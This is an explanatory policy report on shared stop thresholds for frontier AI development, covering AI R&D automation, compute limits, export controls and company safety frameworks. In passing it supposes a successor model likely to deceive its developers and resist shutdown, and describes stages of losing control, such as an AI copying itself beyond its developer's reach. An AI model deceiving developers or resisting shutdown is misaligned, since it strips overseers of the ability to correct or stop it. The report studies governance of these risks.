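# Shared Stop Thresholds for Advanced AI Development

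## What is a stop threshold, and what would make it shared?

A stop threshold is a level of some measured quantity at which an AI developer must halt specified work. The quantity could be a model's score on a test, the amount of computation used to train it, or the share of the developer's own research that the model can carry out. A shared threshold binds several rival developers to the same level, measured the same way and with the same consequence. The usual argument for sharing is that a developer that stops alone may just lose its place to one that doesn't.

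Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each finish a new model in the same month and find that it can do most of their AI research. It takes a problem, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results. Researchers at A suspect that the next model, built largely by this one, will be much stronger and that they will understand it less well. Some would like to wait. They also assume that B has a similar model. What, if anything, obliges either company to stop?

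Two companies report that they have partly automated their AI research. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That was up from under 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher that can set its own questions by March 2028, Fortune (2026) reported. The leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, as Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but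 the plans their leaders have floated depend on the companies cooperating with each other and, to some extent, on regulation.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. That level keeps rising, so a frontier model from 2024 is ordinary by 2026.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten (10²⁶ FLOP is ten times 10²⁵). Training compute is attractive to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is only a stand-in for what the model can do, because better data and better algorithms yield more capability from the same compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers this limitation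 in its appendix on thresholds.

*Capability* means what a model can do, as far as tests show. One common measure is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a length of about four minutes for a Claude model released in March 2024 and twelve hours for one from two years later.

*Control* means that people can oversee a system, correct it and shut it down. They can lose it in stages. One early marker, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is that a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre. By the time later, more obvious markers appear, governments may no longer be able to intervene.

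*AI R&D automation* is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that improves AI systems. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, found that public knowledge of this automation comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies.

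*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build theirs. The idea goes back at least to a 1966 prediction of an "intelligence explosion", cited in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). A company can automate nine-tenths of its research and still have people choosing what to work on. Once AI makes those choices too, the speed of research is limited mostly by the supply of compute rather than by human attention. Anthropic considers recursive self-improvement neither inevitable nor yet achieved. Nobody knows how quickly a company could go from automating most of its research to having AI direct it, which is much of the reason for agreeing on a stop threshold beforehand.

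### Seven parts of a stop rule

A sentence such as "we will stop if it gets dangerous" is too vague for A and B to follow. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. AI Futures Project sorts proposals for slowing AI by the quantity they act on, the kind of limit, the authority behind it, the auditor and what the auditor may see. Neither list quite covers a complete rule, which has seven parts. The table shows them for an invented rule between A and B.

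| Part | The invented rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The share of a fixed list of 60 AI research tasks that a company's best model, released or not, completes without human help |
| Level | 50 percent, or 30 tasks |
| Who measures | Outside evaluators with employee-like access to both companies, who test each new model within two weeks of its training |
| Who decides | A panel of five: two members from each company and a chair whom both accept. Three votes settle whether a model has crossed the line |
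| What must halt | Every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and all use in AI research of the model that crossed. Customers keep the products they already have |
| Whom it binds | A and B. If either crosses, both halt |
| What permits a restart | The panel accepts a safety case for the next model: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its risk is below a stated level. Without one, the halt lapses after twelve months unless the panel renews it |

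Suppose A's model completes 33 of the tasks. The evaluators report 55 percent, the panel votes, and both companies stop their large training runs. B's best model completes 24. B will complain, with some reason, that it has to stop at 40 percent when it never reached the threshold. But if the rule stopped only A, B could keep training until it reached the threshold, and A's lead of nine tasks would shrink to three or fewer. A would foresee this and have a motive to keep its best model from the evaluators.

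Each missing part causes a different problem. Without a panel, the evaluators might get 48 or 52 percent depending on how they score a half-finished task, and each company would pick the figure that suited it. If the rule halted training but allowed research, A could use its model to search for better algorithms all year and start a much stronger training run the day the halt ended. Drafters most easily forget the rules for restarting. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that these have had little attention, and distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which loosens a limit, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement. A rule with neither has no agreed end, so it lasts until someone loses patience and abandons it.

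### Pacing, red lines and reporting thresholds

Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capability without halting it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The term was prominent in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked for tools to slow development in this way. In September, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

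The line between stopping and pacing is not sharp. One scheme from AI Futures Project would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. If the customers' share were 100 percent, the same scheme would be a pause. Finke points out that under a ban on training runs above a fixed size, better data and algorithms would keep improving the models below the limit, so in effect the ban is pacing. The Institute for Progress, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, rightly calls the term vague. As a working test, a rule contains a stop threshold, whatever its sponsors call it, if it requires a named activity to end when a particular observation is made.

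A red line is an outcome that nobody may ever permit, such as an AI system copying itself beyond its developer's reach. It has no condition for restarting work, because nothing is supposed to make the outcome acceptable. Some people think certain levels of capability are red lines, and Finke concludes that an agreement on their terms would contain no condition for relaxing it. A stop threshold set some distance before a red line can help protect it by halting work before the forbidden outcome becomes possible.

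Most thresholds now in use trigger something milder than a stop. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists both alongside companies' own thresholds, which trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Crossing a legal compute threshold leads to risk assessment, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats such thresholds only as an initial filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that they should stay in that role because compute is too poor an indicator of whether a risk is acceptable. A few company policies go further. Meta commits in its policy that "we will stop development" if it cannot mitigate a critical risk, according to *Evaluating AI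 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but this commitment binds only Meta.

### Three degrees of sharing

Rivals can share a number, a measurement or an obligation, and each of these asks more of them than the one before.

A and B can accept the same limit and apply it honestly, yet act differently because they count differently. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, and each uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the main training of a model and another 4 × 10²⁴ on later training by trial and error. A adds the two, gets 1.2 × 10²⁵ and stops. B counts only the main training and continues. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of a lack of clarity in how people count FLOP. Its own appendix is an example, since it gives the unit as operations per second, which is a speed, while the European and American rules count total operations.

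Measures of research automation are even more open to interpretation. Anthropic's index grades each piece of work on a six-step scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reports that in August 2026, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work and at least "collaborated" on more than 90 percent, while none of it was fully autonomous. If a shared line were set at "half of all AI research", Anthropic would be well past it if collaboration counts, about halfway to it if only leading counts, and still at zero if the standard is full autonomy. Claude also did the grading. OpenAI's finding about its research intern rested on OpenAI's own metrics, so the two announcements of September 2026 do not show which company is closer to a common line.

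Sometimes the measurement relies more on staff opinion than on tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside evaluator's check on an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, found that models had already hit the ceiling on most autonomy tests. The company's judgement that its model could not easily replace junior researchers therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The staff may well have been right, but B could ask 16 of its own people the same question about an equally capable model and get a different answer, even though both companies had followed the same procedure.

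A and B can share a test and an examiner and still have different obligations. If A must halt at 50 percent and B need only file a notice, the agreement harms A and slows the field very little. Anthropic's view is that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop "under the same conditions", each able to verify that the others have stopped. Only the third degree of sharing, a common obligation, changes what A should expect of B. The first two matter because the third cannot work without them.

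### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known attempt at a shared stop is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total has since passed 31,000.

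Judged against the seven parts, the letter did well on what must halt and whom to bind. It left other AI development alone and let existing products stay on the market. It was weaker on the trigger. Critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that training compute was a good proxy, so a pause could cover runs above "some threshold", but it gave no figure. Nobody outside OpenAI could have supplied one with confidence, because the company had left GPT-4's training compute out of its technical report. The letter also did not specify who would measure or who would decide.

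It set a minimum pause of six months, during which laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It did not require training to stay halted if the protocols were not ready by then, and the institute conceded that its wider list of reforms would take longer than six months.

No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but this described its schedule and was not a commitment. Musk launched an AI company in July. The compute proxy was more influential than the call for a pause. American and European rules soon adopted numerical compute thresholds, though these triggered duties other than a pause. In 2025 the institute tried again with a statement calling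 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement included the restart conditions missing in 2023, but it also did not specify a measured level at which to stop.

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He asks, "what would you do with the extra time?" The institute had said that companies would use it to coordinate. Amodei argues that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to gain that time by pacing development while training continues.

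## What limits the pace of AI development today?

Before Company A can train a much larger model, it has to raise money, buy chips, and find a site and electricity for them. Government decisions also affect the pace of development, including whether A's Chinese rivals can buy the same chips. These limits already slow every developer, and if they slow AI enough, an agreed stop may not be needed.

One way to judge whether such a limit could serve as a stop threshold is to compare two possible successors to A's current model. They cost the same to train and customers would find them equally useful, but the second is much more likely to deceive its developers and resist shutdown. If the limit would not restrict the second model more than the first, it may still slow AI development, but it will tighten and loosen for reasons unrelated to danger.

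### Money

AI companies have to pay for much of their computing before they know what it will earn. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

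Anthropic's revenue has also grown quickly, rising from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed compute it bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year deals.

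Committing to compute years ahead is cheaper. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, most of them for compute and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later put the total at $900.9 billion, stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would take in over a year if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it is not about to run out of money. The commitments cap how fast it can grow, but they also give it a strong reason not to stop, because a company with bills this large cannot easily let its computers sit idle.

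Investors could still stop funding AI development. The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 percent on November 5 (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, described worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. These worries did not depend on a fear of losing control of AI. Anthropic still raised about $81 billion two weeks later, in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever.

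A's two successors would earn the same, so investors would have no financial reason to treat them differently. A visible disaster might give them one, through lawsuits and lost customers, but a model that hid its faults would attract capital as easily as an honest one. OpenAI is a partial exception. It said in September that it would hold off on going public this year while it continued its safety efforts, Huamani and Chan reported. The delay postpones a very large source of funds, but OpenAI named no level of risk at which the offering would go ahead, and the delay did not oblige it to stop training anything.

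### Chips and memory

Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. One is TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models. Supply is growing fast, but Epoch AI finds that demand still exceeds it. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of two million H100s (an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit).

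AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, without which they spend much of their time waiting for data. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, as reported in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent in 2026. So far, AI companies are getting memory that might otherwise go into cheap phones.

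A more capable model makes the shortage worse because more customers want to use it. But sellers ration scarce chips and memory largely by price and long contracts, so the shortage slows the field while favouring the developers with the most profitable models, who can outbid everyone else. It would favour A's successor equally whether that model was treacherous or well-behaved.

### Electricity and places to build

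Computing capacity that a company has contracted for still has to be "powered, permitted and online", as an analyst puts it in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, and local opposition, grid connections and construction can all delay it. If a site opens late, Anthropic would have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. All of these would hurt the business, but none would require it to stop training, since a company short of chips could reduce its customers' share before its researchers'.

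Local opposition to data centres has become a serious obstacle. On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across 10 states (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers*).

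These objections concern the building. A data centre uses as much water and power to train a dangerous model as a harmless one, and its neighbours cannot tell which kind it is training. Some voters may have hoped to slow AI in general, but a town that refuses a data centre restricts construction only within its own borders, and the company can look for another town.

### The same money buys more each year

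AI would continue to improve even if the supply of money, chips and power stopped growing tomorrow, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, a developer pays about 8 percent of the original price after a year, a thirteenfold fall. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

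The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter when that level is new, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Mathematics also got cheaper faster than games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier studies that found annual declines from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye warn against treating their own number as exact.

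One reader of the article, Nils Lehr, objected that investors are keeping prices low by covering the companies' losses. That probably explains some of the low prices, but it cannot explain most of them at Anthropic, which had an operating margin of 15 percent in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay and charges for a donation programme. Another reader pointed out that real work also takes retries, checking and human approval, whose costs may fall much more slowly. This seems right, and it means that the thirteenfold figure overstates how quickly useful work is getting cheaper.

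The estimate covers the cost of running models, not training them, but it still bears on the pace of development because AI systems now do part of the research. If A's chips can run 1,000 copies of a model that works as a junior researcher, then in a year the same chips might run several thousand copies of an equally skilled one. The gain is smaller for a fixed stock of chips than for a fixed budget, since some of the saving comes from newer and cheaper hardware. But Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of computing, so better models and software must account for much of the fall. A fixed budget or a fixed number of chips therefore holds AI back less each month.

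Falling costs also put a company that stops alone at a disadvantage. The best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If a company at the frontier stopped development for a year, some of its customers could run a similarly capable model on their own computers.

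### Are cost and hardware brake enough?

Some people would argue that concern about stop thresholds is unnecessary because AI will reach physical and financial limits first. They have good evidence. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", and if so, a shortage of compute would slow progress. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running frontier models has been rising between threefold and eighteenfold a year, even as any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. The newest models, which a stop rule would target, are therefore the most expensive to use.

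The recent growth in compute spending also probably cannot last. If Anthropic's compute bill of about $40 billion a year kept quadrupling each year, it would reach $160 billion a year in late 2027 and $640 billion a year in late 2028. One year of spending at the late 2028 rate would exceed the total of $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur under its existing commitments by the end of 2030. Anthropic may sign more contracts, but it is unlikely to sign enough to sustain this growth.

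Chip shortages slow AI development, but the leading models improved rapidly in 2026 even though chips were scarce all year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, and notes that evaluations meant to last for years now lose their usefulness within months. METR calculated that the first stage of OpenAI's model training has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

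Progress might have been even faster with unlimited chips, but nobody can observe that world. Even a strong limit on progress has to take effect at the right time. If A's model takes over most of A's research in 2027 and spending growth slows in 2028, the slowdown comes too late for the decision A and B face. If the model comes later, slower growth will have given them valuable extra time, but they would still reach the same capability eventually, and nothing would make them stop and check whether it was safe to continue.

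### Export controls and distillation

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Officials could in principle use these restrictions to slow AI progress when they see danger, but they have tightened and loosened them for other reasons.

President Trump said in 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), this followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and the eventual easing came after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. From January 15, 2026, officials considered applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include sufficient US supply, independent testing of the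 chips in the United States, and checks on customers and remote access, none of which depends on how dangerous a model the buyer might train.

ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by May 11 officials had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Three people told reporters that the head of the export-control agency had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Then the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s ended up in storage in Hong Kong. In November Nvidia stopped shipping them to China without explaining why.

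Meanwhile US officials closed gaps in the controls on chip exports. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026), the export-control agency, told exporters to keep seeking licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China, even when their data centres are elsewhere. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. A rule of November 16 requires overseas data centres to identify Chinese companies that rent American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule came days after Huang resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China.

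Trade talks, lobbying, suspected smuggling and Chinese industrial policy explain most of these changes. An alarming Chinese model might well lead US officials to tighten the controls, so the controls could partly pass the test. But the tighter controls would restrict Chinese companies, and A could still train an equally alarming model in Texas.

Export controls also matter to a stop because they help determine the US lead over China, which is roughly how long US developers could halt before Chinese developers caught up. If Chinese companies are eight months behind, A and B might be able to stop for several months and stay ahead, but if the gap is two months, a stop that excludes China would achieve very little. This is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the US government to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

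The hardware gap is wide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The H200s that US officials approved would not have closed the gap. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the whole approved batch, if it had arrived, would have supplied roughly half as much computing power as Broadcom's TPU shipments for one quarter.

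The gap between models looked much smaller than the gap in hardware, at least in March 2026. Stanford HAI lists Anthropic's best model at 1,503 and Alibaba's at 1,449 on a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers. Under the usual rating formula, people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time. These votes are a poor guide to a model's ability to do AI research, so the true lead may be larger, but hardware alone clearly does not determine it.

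One disputed explanation for the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already paid to discover how to solve a problem, so another developer can learn from the model's answers with much less computing. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), a US official calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese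 developers call it one factor among several.

If the US official is right, chip controls protect the lead less than they seem to, because rivals get some of the benefit of US companies' chips through ordinary use of the models. In that case, a US halt would also be somewhat safer than the lead suggests, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the models already on sale but would have no stronger ones to copy.

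### National politics

Of these influences, only government could, in principle, respond directly to danger, and it could restrict every US developer at once. Huamani and Chan write that the companies have so far raced ahead with the approval of a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China.

Politics does respond partly to danger. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, and within days Amodei, Altman, Musk and other industry leaders said development needed to slow down. The warning set off that debate in a way that a fall in profits or a shortage of chips would not have. By November, Amodei could point to a planned hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to a White House accord that encouraged outside evaluators inside AI companies.

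But officials' responses depend on what they hear about and on their other priorities at the time. They can learn of a resignation from the news, but not of a worrying result that a company keeps to itself. Trump suggested in November that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on chip sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If officials will delay a chip restriction to protect a trade truce, A cannot count on them to act promptly on an evaluator's report. An alarming test result that persuades one official to call for a halt may also persuade another that the United States must build the next model before China does.

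## Do the AI companies' own safety policies set a common stopping point?

A cannot count on officials to stop B in time, but the companies could also bind themselves to stop. Most large ones have published safety policies, and in 2024 sixteen companies jointly promised to stop under certain conditions. If they had all chosen the same conditions, A and B would already have a shared threshold.

### The Seoul commitments

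The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the original signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable without further safeguards. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*).

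Each company could set its own threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the text, an intolerable risk is one that the company itself deems intolerable. Company A could therefore set a low threshold and company B a very high one, and both would meet their commitments even if B never stopped. The companies also agreed to consult governments and others about the thresholds, and to publish them before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Separately, 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government.

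Compliance was patchy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found twelve companies with a published policy, including ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories. This count seems to predate the revisions of 2026. The six signatories missing from it were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

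METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve policies. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had them, but xAI's did not. Six of the sixteen original signatories had therefore turned the central promise they made in Seoul into a written condition. Meta, one of the six, promises to stop if a critical risk is unmitigated.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

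Anthropic published the first version of its own policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Under that version, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

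Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on February 24, 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and is still in force in December 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding standards are in the industry category, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise because keeping it might later have bad consequences, and no other company took on an obligation in exchange. Anthropic gives the usual argument for sharing a threshold, that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But it concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

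Earlier revisions had loosened the policy in smaller ways. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help) to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards. It also lengthened the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, and dropped a required sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the danger level. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below.

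Anthropic gave sensible explanations for most of these changes. For instance, rushed tests were often poor, and nobody knew how to calculate the buffer reliably. The 2026 versions also added outside reviews, public risk reports and new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company. The public can now see more of Anthropic's reasoning, but fewer findings would require the company to stop.

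### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". It dropped that limit in Version 2, published in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

The framework may soon change again, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used the existing levels when it classified a new model on September 1. The people who assess models under the framework may also have changed. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI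 preparedness team* (2026).

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has issued four versions of its policy since May 2024. The latest, version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated April 17. It uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The April revision merged the levels for AI research with those for misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and added a lower tier of tracked levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, judges the new version an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

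### Twofold and fivefold acceleration

All three companies watch for AI that automates AI research, so that capability is the most natural candidate for a common threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic define it in enough detail to compare.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and calls the highest level in each Critical. For self-improvement, Critical means fully automated AI research, and either of two indicators would show it. The leading indicator, meant to appear before progress speeds up, is an AI agent that does a research scientist's work better than people do. The lagging indicator is AI bringing about a generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take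 about four weeks at that pace.

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough for such a model. This is a real stop threshold, though OpenAI decides when a model has reached it and which safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic also has two ways of reaching its threshold. One is that its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. (This five is a ratio of costs and has nothing to do with OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.) The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

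- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even faster acceleration.

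Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples its compute each year and, through better algorithms, triples what it gets from each unit of compute, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, it would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Five times the rate would mean a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, if it lasted a whole year. A company could double its researchers' productivity without reaching the threshold, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

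Suppose A uses Anthropic's definition and B uses OpenAI's, and in 2024 each needed 20 weeks to produce a new generation of model. Both now need eight weeks, and both attribute this 2.5-fold speed-up to AI. A has crossed its threshold, but its policy does not require it to halt. B would have to halt at the Critical level, but under the lagging indicator it will not reach that level until a generation takes four weeks, so both keep training. B might stop earlier if it decided that its research agent was superhuman, but the leading indicator has no numerical threshold and B alone decides whether it has been met.

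*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's lagging indicator would come years' worth of progress too late, and that OpenAI defines "generational improvement" and "several months" too vaguely to measure. It also notes that the safety documentation for GPT-5.5 shows no external evaluation for self-improvement. This seems to me the hardest flaw to excuse, because OpenAI used external evaluators for every other tracked category.

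Anthropic's doubling threshold also has a gap, which the company acknowledged when it revised the definition in July 2026. Suppose a chip shortage would cut A's yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since two threefold gains multiply to a ninefold gain, but A is moving no faster than before, so it has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue steadily and never accelerate. That may be right, but a chip shortage could still prevent the rule from detecting the automation of research, which is its purpose.

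### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold has already been tested. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research in an earlier risk report, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it. In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures.

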